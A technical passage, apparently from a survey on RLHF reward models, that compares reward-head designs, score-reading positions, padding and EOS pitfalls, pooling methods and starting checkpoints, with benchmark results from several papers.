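For response A, the sum is 2.08 + 2.80 + 1.71 = 6.59. Response B is slightly more helpful and coherent, but its lower correctness lowers its sum by 0.48, leaving it about 0.3 below A. This difference is not a log-odds, because the model was never trained on the Bradley–Terry loss. Before using goodness in PPO, the team subtracted its mean over the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by its standard deviation.

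A fixed weighted sum of linear outputs is also linear. Adding up the rows of W with the same weights gives a single vector whose dot product with h is the goodness score, apart from a constant. A single linear unit can therefore compute any score that the five-output head can. The advantages of the five-output head are that it can be trained on richer labels and that developers can inspect the separate ratings or change the weights without retraining.

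Wang, Dong and colleagues give two arguments for training on ratings. The first is that longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on preferences may reward length itself. Training the model to predict verbosity as well can help it separate length from quality. The second is that ratings make scores comparable across prompts. After Bradley–Terry training, a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 2 on another.

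The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 from Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA language model, scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 preference pairs that cover chat, safety and reasoning. A smaller one built from Llama 3 70B scored 88.8%. The same Llama model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five attributes but only one annotator per response. The quality of the ratings probably mattered more than the number of outputs, since the scores differed so much with the same five attributes. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so those two outputs carry much the same information.

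### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights work poorly when different prompts call for different qualities. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that safety should count heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little for a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, has a linear layer with 19 outputs, and a small network called the gating layer sets the weights on those outputs for each prompt.

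The gating layer takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and ends in a softmax, so its 19 weights are positive and add up to 1. The causal mask prevents the response from affecting these weights. Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a full answer scores 0.3 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, the refusal gets 0.76 and the answer gets 0.40. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the refusal gets 0.27 and the answer gets 0.75.

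Most of the 19 outputs rise with verbosity, and positive weights would pass that bias on to the final score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore correct each output first:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

They choose λ_i so that r′_i has no rank correlation with the verbosity output on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. The correlation can return on other kinds of text. With g_i(x) for the weight that the gating layer gives output i on prompt x, the final score is

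R = g_1(x) r′_1 + … + g_19(x) r′_19.

For any one prompt, the reward is still a linear function of the response's hidden state, but the direction changes from prompt to prompt. The model can therefore handle the example of long and short answers, which an ordinary linear head cannot, but it is harder to analyse. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, uses the average of the 19 rows as an approximate reward direction for ArmoRM and warns that any single direction would be misleading.

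Training ArmoRM took little compute because the body stayed frozen. The body came from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The team saved its hidden states and fitted the 19 outputs by linear regression on a CPU, using ratings from eight datasets. They then trained the gating layer on ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its body. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat prompts, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easier chat prompts. The Nemotron-4 340B reward model scored 89.3 overall. All three overall scores include some older test sets at half weight.

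Since the body did not change, its hidden states must already have contained information that the original linear head did not use. The result does not show how much the gate contributed, because the new layers were also trained on ratings and preferences that the original head may never have trained on. A fair test would be to train a plain linear head on the same frozen hidden states and preference data.

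### A bottleneck that separates causes from side effects

A more elaborate head is designed to keep irrelevant features, such as length, out of the score without a developer having to name them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their version CausalRM and test it only on text. CausalRM splits the information in the hidden state h between two shorter vectors. The vector z_c, with 128 entries, is meant to hold what causes people to prefer a response, and z_n, with 512 entries, is meant to hold everything else. The score is a linear function of z_c only.

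During training, the program draws both vectors at random from normal distributions, whose means and variances it computes from h. Four additions to the Bradley–Terry loss push the information to the right place:

- A penalty pulls the distribution of z_c towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much z_c can carry.
- The same kind of penalty applies to z_n.
- A decoder has to reconstruct h from the two vectors together, so that information missing from z_c ends up in z_n.
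- An extra head learns to predict preferences from z_n, and training changes the rest of the network to make that prediction fail.

The last step uses gradient reversal. The extra head is trained as usual, but the sign of its gradient is flipped before it passes to the layers below, so those layers learn to remove from z_n the information that helped the extra head.

Yang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. On maths problems like those in training, their method raised pairwise accuracy from 67.9% with a standard linear head to 70.1%, and on other maths datasets from 83.0% to 85.6%. In dialogue, the gains were 1.7 points on familiar data and 2.6 points on new data. However, on MATH, a set of competition problems, the method scored lower than the standard head, at 58.4% against 60.2%.

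The difference was much larger in a test with a planted false clue. The team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and only 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, they added it to 30% of each. The standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue data dropped by 11.4 points, and CausalRM's by 1.7.

Training took slightly longer than for the standard model on the same hardware, at 6.5 hours against 6.2. Getting the parts to work together is harder. Accuracy on familiar maths problems was below that of the plain linear head both with a single bottleneck in place of the two vectors (66.1%) and with two vectors but no penalty on either (60.4%).

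CausalRM computes the mean of z_c from h with a linear projection. If a developer scores responses with that mean instead of a random draw, the path from h to the score is again a single linear unit. The improvement would then come from how the extra parts shape the body and the direction during training.

### Heads that express uncertainty

A single score does not distinguish a response that the model can judge well from one unlike anything in its training data. A distributional head adds a measure of doubt. In a simple version, it has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability of a preference is then

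P(i preferred to j) = Φ[(μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 point and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 92%. If both are 2, it falls to 64%. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a developer who trains only on preferences has to fix the scale in some other way.

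A quantile head outputs several points of the distribution, such as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Its loss weights overestimates and underestimates differently depending on the percentile. For the 90th percentile, an output that is 1 point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and one that is 1 point too high adds 0.1, so training moves the output toward a value that about 90% of the ratings fall below. This loss needs numerical ratings, not preference pairs.

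Wang, Dong and colleagues got a distribution over ratings from an ordinary regression head. They scaled the predicted rating to a number r between 0 and 1, then used a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r to give each rating level a probability. They chose the parameters to match the spread of ratings in the training data, and used the probabilities to train a policy towards chosen ratings. A predicted rating of 3 out of 4, for example, gives r = 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.35 rating points. Because the spread depends only on r, every response with a predicted rating of 3 gets the same distribution, however unusual it is.

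### Several heads or several models

Disagreement between several scorers is another measure of uncertainty. Putting K scalar heads on one body provides these scorers with little extra compute, because the extra heads add very few parameters and the body runs once per response.

If the heads are linear, their average is also a single linear unit, so the useful information is in how much their scores differ. Suppose three heads give one response scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and another response scores of 2.5, 1.2 and −0.1. The second response has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, but a cautious developer who ranks responses by their lowest score would choose the first. The heads' zero points are arbitrary, so the developer has to align them before comparing lowest scores.

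Heads that share a body also share its mistakes. If the body gives a true statement and a false one nearly the same hidden state, linear heads with weights of ordinary size will all score the two about equally, and their agreement will look like confidence. Separately trained bodies can make different mistakes, but using K bodies takes K times the memory and computation.

Zhang and colleagues combined reward models with separate bodies from two model families, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, both trained on the same seven datasets. On multimodal benchmarks, the two models averaged 81.0% and 78.1% individually, and averaging their reward scores raised the result to 82.6%. On text benchmarks, they averaged 74.8% and 81.1%, and the combination got 80.7%, slightly below the better model. Adding a third model, trained only on text, raised the text result to 82.7%. Weighting the models by their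 accuracy on held-out data did worse than a plain average on both kinds of benchmark.

Higher accuracy on fixed test pairs does not guarantee protection against overoptimization. An ensemble protects against it only if its members disagree about the responses that the policy exploits. *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives its conclusion in its title. The subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a more guarded conclusion, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", a term for much the same failure.

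## Which token the score is read from

The scalar head takes a single hidden state as input, so it can be applied at any token. Most programs apply it to every token at once, which produces one number per token for each text, and the developer has to choose which one to use as the score.

Because of the causal mask, the scalar head's output at each token depends only on the text up to that token. If a response reads "The capital is Paris. No, it is Lyon.", the output at the first full stop cannot reflect the mistake that follows, so the score has to come from the end of the response.

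The score can be read from the last text token of the response or from the EOS token after it. EOS is the safer choice, because the hidden state at the last text token doesn't show that the response stops there. For example, "Paris" could be a complete answer or the start of "Paris is not the capital". *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) compares the two positions in a search model that turns texts into vectors. The top result was correct for 18.1% of queries when the vector came from the EOS token and for 3.0% when it came from the last text token, which can be just punctuation. The gap may be smaller for reward models, since they have a different task.

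In OpenAI's 2019 tests on writing style, every prompt filled 64 tokens and every response 24, so the code always read the score from the 88th token and did not have to search for the end of the response. OpenAI's later summarisation code stopped generating at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which made responses differ in length. Huang and colleagues wrote in a 2023 account for Hugging Face that this code read the score from the token before EOS, but in their 2024 paper they wrote that it read the score from EOS itself. A model can learn to give its score at either position, provided that the program reads the same one in training and in use.

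### Finding the end of a response

For their own reward models, Huang and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Put a space before the response and an EOS token after it.
2. Join the response to the prompt, and fill each row on the right with a separate padding token until all rows in the batch have the same length.
3. Run the reward model, which outputs one number per position.
4. Find the first padding token in each row, step back one position, and read the number there. If a row has no padding, read its last position.

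Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which is seven tokens long in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the responses "Paris" and "The capital is Paris." Counting positions from 0, as programs do, the batch looks like this:

| Position | 0–6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | prompt | Paris | EOS | padding | padding | padding | padding |
| Row 2 | prompt | The | capital | is | Paris | . | EOS |

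In row 1, the first padding token is at position 9, so the score is read from position 8. Row 2 has no padding, so its score is read from position 12.

A program that always reads the last position gets row 2 right but takes the score for row 1 from a padding token. Suppose row 1 has a score of 1.2 at position 8 and −3.0 at position 12, and row 2 has a score of 0.5 at position 12. The correct difference is 0.7, which gives "Paris" a 67% chance of being the preferred response. Reading row 1 at position 12 changes the difference to −3.5 and the chance to 3%.

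This fault affects only the shorter texts in a batch, so it can look like a bias for or against short responses. A developer can test for it by scoring a short text alone, where it needs no padding, and then in a batch with a longer one; the two scores should match. If the training program has the same fault, the model may learn to give its scores at padding positions, and the problem then appears only when someone scores texts one at a time.

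In reinforcement learning, the search for padding has to start after the prompt. The program generates a batch of responses by adding tokens on the right, so it pads the prompts on the left to make them end at the same position. A search from the start of such a row would often find the first padding token at position 0, and one step back gives −1, which in Python is the index of the last position in the row.

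### Scores at the other positions

The numbers before the EOS token look nothing like scores. Huang and colleagues print them for a summary of a Reddit post, from a reward model with one billion parameters:

| Token | Be | en | with | GF | for | … | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

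The score of this summary is 0.65. In all the responses examined, the head's outputs at other tokens were almost always negative. The training objective doesn't require this, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the two scores at the EOS tokens of a preference pair. Training does change the hidden states at earlier tokens, because the EOS token attends to them, but it sets no target for the head's outputs there.

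In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained standard reward models from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, then compared the two responses in each held-out pair using the score at the middle of each response. Pairwise accuracy was 48% to 60%, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token, so reading the score from the wrong position can reduce a good reward model's accuracy to near chance.

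### Padding faults

Many language models have no padding token, because their developers pretrained them on documents packed end to end with EOS tokens between them. A common workaround is to use EOS for padding too. The search for the first padding token then stops at the response's own EOS token, and the program reads the score one position earlier, at the last token before EOS. In the batch above, it would read positions 7 and 11 instead of 8 and 12. If the model learned to give its score at EOS, both scores come from positions where it wasn't trained to give one.

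The problem is worse if an EOS token also follows the prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the standard input format as a beginning-of-sequence token, the prompt, EOS, the response and another EOS. The search would then stop at the EOS after the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so they would get the same score, and the training loss would stay at 0.693.

Padding with EOS can also damage the policy. Training programs usually leave padding out of the loss, so a model fine-tuned with EOS padding does not learn to produce EOS and often keeps writing past the end of its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend a separate padding token. In GPT-2's tokenizer, a new token gets the index 50,257, one past the last row of the embedding matrix. A developer can enlarge the matrix or, as Huang and colleagues did in their earlier reproduction, replace the index with 0 before running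 the model and mask those positions.

Left padding needs two corrections that right padding does not. First, the program has to mask the padding explicitly, because the causal mask only prevents tokens from affecting those before them, and left padding comes before the text. Second, the program has to correct the position numbers. If two padding tokens precede a text of four tokens, the text occupies positions 2 to 5 in the row, but its tokens should be numbered 0 to 3.

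With these corrections, the side the padding is on hardly affects the score. In the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model that Huang and colleagues trained, the average score differed by 0.0005 between left and right padding. If the two texts in a preference pair differed by that much, the model would predict a 50.01% preference for the higher-scoring one. Positive and negative differences cancel in an average, so the scores of single texts may change by more. But if one text's score changes by a whole point when the padding switches sides, the mask or the position numbers are probably wrong.

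### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text and special tokens that a program puts around each message in a conversation to mark who wrote it. If the template in use differs from the one in training, the tokens around the end of the response, where the score is read, may differ from those the model was trained on. The reward model still returns plausible numbers without an error. The usual symptom is lower pairwise accuracy than in training, for short and long texts alike and at any batch size.

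Huang and colleagues end every prompt with "TL;DR:" and no space, and start every summary with a space. Moving that space to the prompt would produce different tokens from the same visible text. Public reward models vary so much in such formatting details that *Reward Auditor* runs each one with the default settings from its official page where they exist. A developer can check for a mismatch by formatting one example with both the training program and the scoring program and printing the token indices from each.

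### Missing EOS tokens

Truncating a long text on the right removes the EOS token at its end. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports this problem with a reward model based on Mistral 7B. In a batch of five texts, three ended in EOS and two in ordinary tokens, although the evaluators had set the tokenizer to add EOS. The two truncated texts also started with two beginning-of-sequence tokens instead of one, probably because the chat template and the tokenizer each added one.

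Shortening the prompt instead keeps the end of the response intact. Huang and colleagues allow 512 tokens for a prompt and drop the last paragraph of any post that exceeds the limit. In one of their examples, this shortens the prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

During reinforcement learning, a response can reach the length limit (53 tokens for Huang and colleagues) before the policy generates an EOS token. The reward model would still score such a response, but from a position that its training loss never covered, so Huang and colleagues replace that score with a fixed −1. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same, following Ziegler and colleagues, who gave −1 to continuations without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. The fixed score also discourages responses that don't finish within the limit.

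Giving responses without an EOS token a fixed score of −1 penalizes them only if finished responses score higher. For one Reddit post, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave 2.87 to the summary from a PPO-trained policy, −1.66 to the human reference and −3.42 to the SFT model's summary. A policy early in training, still close to the SFT model, could have gained about 2.4 points on this post by leaving out the EOS token. A developer can prevent this by setting the fixed score below the scores of nearly all finished responses.

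### A dedicated reward token

A token that never occurs in ordinary text is easier to find than EOS. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models for tasks that require several tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation. It put such a token between the response and EOS, and applied the loss only at that token. The loss was −log σ(r) for the preferred attempt and −log(1 − σ(r)) for the rejected one, which makes σ(r) an estimate of the probability that the attempt is correct.

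If the text contains several such tokens, a score can be read from each. In a second kind of reward model, Nath and colleagues scored each step of an attempt and chose, from 30 attempts, the one with the highest-scoring step. The chosen attempt was correct 60.3% of the time when the token came after the tool's output and 55.4% when it came before, where the score could not depend on the output. Adding a token after every part of a step lowered accuracy to 49.5% with the output included and 45.7% without it. Nath and colleagues think the finer labels were noisier and constrained the model too much.

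They did not test a reward token against EOS. In the video comparison by Lian and colleagues, an added token did better than the last token of the input, but many ties lowered the last-token result, so the gap may not carry over to text. According to Huang and colleagues, Andrej Karpathy has said that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a dedicated token. A new token's embedding starts out untrained, so a developer who uses LoRA has to train and save that embedding along with the head.

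Special tokens also let a model score several responses in one run. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a prompt and up to four responses in one sequence, with a separator token between responses, and read a score at the last token of each response. With four responses, this was up to 3.9 times faster than scoring them separately. Average accuracy on six multimodal benchmarks rose from 54.0% to 64.8% with one model as the body and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. Because of the causal mask, a response's score can depend on earlier responses but not on later ones. The team shuffled the order during training to keep the model from favouring a position, but a response's score may still change with the responses placed before it.

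### Pooling over several positions

Pooling combines the hidden states at many tokens into one vector before the head scores it. The simplest form is the mean. For a response of T tokens and a linear head without a bias, the score is

r = w · (h_1 + … + h_T) / T = (w · h_1 + … + w · h_T) / T

which is the average of the numbers at all the tokens. Each position then contributes to the loss, so training gives all of them a role. In a response of 500 tokens, the position of a single wrong digit has a weight of only 1/500, although later hidden states can also reflect the mistake.

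In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) compared the last token with the mean, using the same body, training data and multilayer head for both. They trained on about 40,500 preference pairs and tested on two benchmarks of response pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Body | RM-Bench, last token | RM-Bench, mean | JudgeBench, last token | JudgeBench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
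| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 63.4 |

Neither the last token nor the mean is consistently better. Miao and colleagues argue that the last token suits tasks where the evidence comes at the end, such as the answer to a maths problem, and that the mean suits qualities spread over the whole response, such as safety. Their results only partly support this. On the safety part of RM-Bench, the mean was 5.0 points better with Qwen3-4B and 2.7 points better with Qwen3-8B, but 6.4 points worse with Phi-3.5-mini. On maths, the two methods were within a point of each other on RM-Bench with both Qwen models. On JudgeBench maths, the last token was 7.2 points better with Qwen3-4B and 1.8 points better with Qwen3-8B.

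The paper's own design computes three scores, one from the last token, one from the mean over all tokens and one from a learned weighted average, and a small network sets the weight of each score. It reached 59.8%, 70.8% and 71.1% on RM-Bench with the three bodies. The design also adds two or three transformer layers on top of the body, so these results do not show how much the pooling contributed.

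Yang, Ma and colleagues found almost no difference either, with average accuracies of 64.8% for the last token of each response and 64.6% for the mean. Combining the first and last tokens gave 62.7% to 63.4%. Pooling helped more in Sharma and colleagues' reward model for peer-review questions. With the last 50 tokens pooled, accuracy averaged over their three criteria was three or four points higher than without pooling, for both kinds of head and whether or not they trained the body. Pooling the last 128 tokens was no better than pooling 50. Their set of labelled examples was small, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

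Pooling scores across tokens may work poorly if the reward model was trained only at EOS. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a similar change on directions that detect concepts in a language model's hidden states. The directions were fitted at the last token, and applying them to every token and keeping the largest value did worse in every case than reading the last token. Hidden states in the middle of a text have different averages and spreads from those at the end, so a direction fitted at the end may not suit them.

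The mean can also work better on other tasks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one test set, the basic method found the right step 39.2% of the time with the mean over the step's tokens and 29.1% with the last token alone. The paper attributes this to the last token's hidden state, which "mostly reflects what comes next". This problem matters less for a reward model, because reward training changes the body so that the last hidden state holds the information needed for the score.

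### Losses on many tokens

Another approach trains the number at every token directly. DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's open-source code for RLHF, applies the Bradley–Terry loss at each position from the first token where the two responses differ. In the batch above, it would compare the number at "Paris" with the number at "The" (position 7), and the number at EOS with the number at "capital" (position 8). The label applies to the complete responses, so it may be wrong or meaningless for partial responses like these.

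Nikulkov instead trains the earlier numbers to predict the final score. Let r_k be the number at token k of the response and r_K the score at EOS. He keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each response, each multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses:

lookahead = (r_0 − r_K)² + (r_1 − r_K)² + … + (r_{K−1} − r_K)²

smoothness = (r_0 − r_1)² + (r_1 − r_2)² + … + (r_{K−1} − r_K)²

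For a response with the numbers −1, 0 and 2, the lookahead term is 9 + 4 = 13 and the smoothness term is 1 + 4 = 5. In each bracket, the program treats the second number as a fixed target, so these terms pull earlier numbers towards later ones but not the reverse. The average is the prediction that minimizes squared error, so each number should approach the average final score of responses that begin the same way, which is the same kind of prediction a value function makes.

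The table compares this method with standard training on held-out pairs for four of the seven bodies. Accuracies are in percent.

| Body | Last token, standard | Last token, added terms | Middle token, standard | Middle token, added terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

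The first half of a response evidently contains much of the information that decides the preference, but after standard training, the score read at that point doesn't reflect it. At the last token, the two methods differed by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who needs only one score per response gains little accuracy from the extra terms.

The intermediate scores can help locate errors. Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored a response that had 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong token and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, one such reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct had an average F1 score of 44.9, while a much larger model trained on labels for each step reached 78.3. The intermediate scores are also forecasts of how a response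 will end, which depends on who writes the rest, so a low score does not always mean the text so far is bad.

### Models that read in both directions

Encoder models such as BERT have no causal mask, so the hidden state at every token can depend on the whole text. Developers usually read the score from a special classification token at position 0, so the program doesn't have to find the end of the text. It still has to mask the padding, because without a causal mask even padding on the right can change the score. Encoders are also less convenient for scoring unfinished responses, because they have to process each partial response separately, while a decoder can score all of them in one run.

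## Which checkpoint to start from

The scalar head is usually initialized randomly, so any abilities a reward model has before reward training come from the checkpoint that provides its other weights. Developers can usually choose among several checkpoints.

A pretrained model is available before post-training begins and has not been tuned to a particular chat style. But its training data may not have included the chat template's special tokens, in which case their embeddings start out untrained.

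An SFT checkpoint already handles the chat template. If the policy starts from the same checkpoint, the reward model will score text much like what that checkpoint generates. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) describes an SFT checkpoint as the standard starting point for a developer's first reward model.

A finished chat model, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has usually been through preference training as well. If that training taught it to tell a sound proof from a flawed one, the reward model may be able to use that ability. The reward model also inherits the preferences of whoever trained the chat model.

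Starting from an earlier reward model may require fewer new comparisons, because its head is already trained and its body already separates good responses from bad ones. ArmoRM took its frozen body from such a model. However, errors from the earlier labels can persist.

A model from another family may be stronger, or better at the relevant subject. Its tokenizer will probably differ from the policy's, so the training program has to decode each response to text and tokenize it again.

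### What InstructGPT started from

InstructGPT's final reward model did not start from the SFT model in the paper's three-stage recipe, although developers often cite it as the precedent for starting from an SFT checkpoint. In the main text, Ouyang and colleagues write that they started from the SFT model with the final unembedding layer removed. But according to the appendix, the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE (reading comprehension). In the shorter conference version, they write only that they fine-tuned GPT-3.

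"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes a reward model that started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public NLP datasets. The paper says this choice was mostly for "historical reasons" and reports similar results when starting from the original GPT-3 or the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, but it gives no figures for the comparison.

Public datasets of this kind were poor preparation for a policy. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of such datasets, 78% of the time. A similar starting point did the reward model no visible harm, perhaps because a reward model never has to write an answer. The amount of preference data may also have helped. The rankings produced roughly 200,000 pairs or more before the team dropped ties, and training on that many pairs can override much of what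 a checkpoint has already learned.

### The argument from shared knowledge

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second generation of open models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues started their reward models from chat checkpoints. They reasoned that a reward model should have the same knowledge as the policy, because one that lacks it may favour hallucinations.

Suppose a user asks when a small museum opened. The policy's first response gives the correct date, 1931, its second gives 1947, and its third says it is unsure. A reward model that has learned the date can score the first response highest, but one that hasn't can score the responses only on their wording. If people in its training data tended to prefer specific answers, it will score both dates above the third response, and reinforcement learning will teach the policy to guess.

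The argument applies only to reward models that know less than the policy. A reward model that knows more can still give a wrong date a lower score, so the argument is not a reason to avoid a stronger model from another family. Touvron and colleagues did not report an experiment comparing starting checkpoints.

For Llama 3, Meta instead trained the reward model on top of the pretrained checkpoint, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is still compatible with the reasoning in the Llama 2 paper, because a language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and the policy started from the same pretrained model. The reward model would lack only what the policy learned later.

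The Llama 3 reward model was also used for an easier task than InstructGPT's. Meta used it to pick the best of several sampled responses as fine-tuning data. Meta trained the policy on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, so there was no reinforcement-learning algorithm to exploit errors in the scores.

### Accuracy by starting checkpoint

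Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different starting checkpoints, preference data and training settings, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of these, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well there, a model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread in scores among the correct ones.

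The table gives the best result for each starting checkpoint when the team trained on a combination of about 270,000 pairs from the Tulu 3 project and about 80,000 from the Skywork collection. The first five checkpoints descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The institute post-trained that model in three successive stages to make Tulu 3, and Meta post-trained it to make Instruct.

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
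|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.0 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 73.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 75.2 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
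| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained | 69.9 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Starting from the finished chat model instead of the pretrained one raised the average by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. About half of each gain came from Ties, which has only 102 prompts but counts for a sixth of the average. Without Ties, the gains are 5.1 and 2.7 points, and Llama Instruct scores higher than Qwen Instruct, at 72.1 against 70.4.

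A reward model tends to share the strengths and weaknesses of the language model it is built from. Qwen's models are good at maths, and the reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% there, higher than either of the 70-billion-parameter reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. Reward models built from the two later stages of Tulu 3 scored 3 to 4 points lower on safety than one built from its SFT stage, which the team says matches the behaviour of the language models.

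Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The maths subset has 183 prompts, so the 3.8-point difference between the first and last stages of Tulu 3 is seven questions. Each row is also the best of several runs, chosen by score on this same benchmark. The team did most of its tuning on Tulu 3 SFT, which should have favoured that checkpoint, so Llama Instruct's lead over it is probably real. Llama Instruct also led by 5.9 points with the Tulu data alone and by 3.8 with Skywork alone.

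The advantage of starting from Qwen Instruct depended on the preference data. The model averaged 63.7 when trained on the Tulu pairs, 64.5 on Skywork and 73.3 on both. It was 2.2 points behind Tulu 3 SFT with Skywork alone and 5.1 points ahead with both datasets. A trial on a small sample of the preference data could therefore lead to the wrong choice of checkpoint.

Factuality scores for the five Llama descendants differ by only 4.4 points, as one would expect if their factual knowledge comes mainly from the pretraining they share. The preference data made a much larger difference. Reward models that started from Tulu 3 SFT scored 74.3% on factuality with the Tulu data and 62.9% with Skywork. Evidently the preference data also have to train the reward model to use the facts already in the checkpoint.

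### Matching the policy

The most accurate reward model may not be the best one for training a given policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting the policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured the trained policy's average score on nine tasks. They also tested best-of-N sampling separately, using each reward model to pick from 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table compares reward models trained with the same learning rate for a single pass through their preference data. Ranges in the table cover two runs.

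| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

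The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Reward models built from the checkpoint the policy started from raised its score by 5.4 to 6.3 points when their training data included the Tulu pairs, whose prompts PPO also used. Reward models built from Llama Instruct raised it by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, although they were more accurate on the benchmark and better at picking from 16 responses. A reward model that the team had deliberately degraded by flipping preference labels scored 42.0 on the benchmark, and it also raised the policy's score by 2.3 points, to 56.4.

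The reward model does not have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two reward models that started from the final, reinforcement-learning stage of Tulu 3 brought the SFT policy to 59.8 and 59.9. Shared pretraining was not enough, however, since the reward model that started from Llama Instruct did worse even though Llama Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model. The knowledge mismatch that worried Touvron and colleagues is also unlikely to explain the gap, because both starting points should encode much the same facts.

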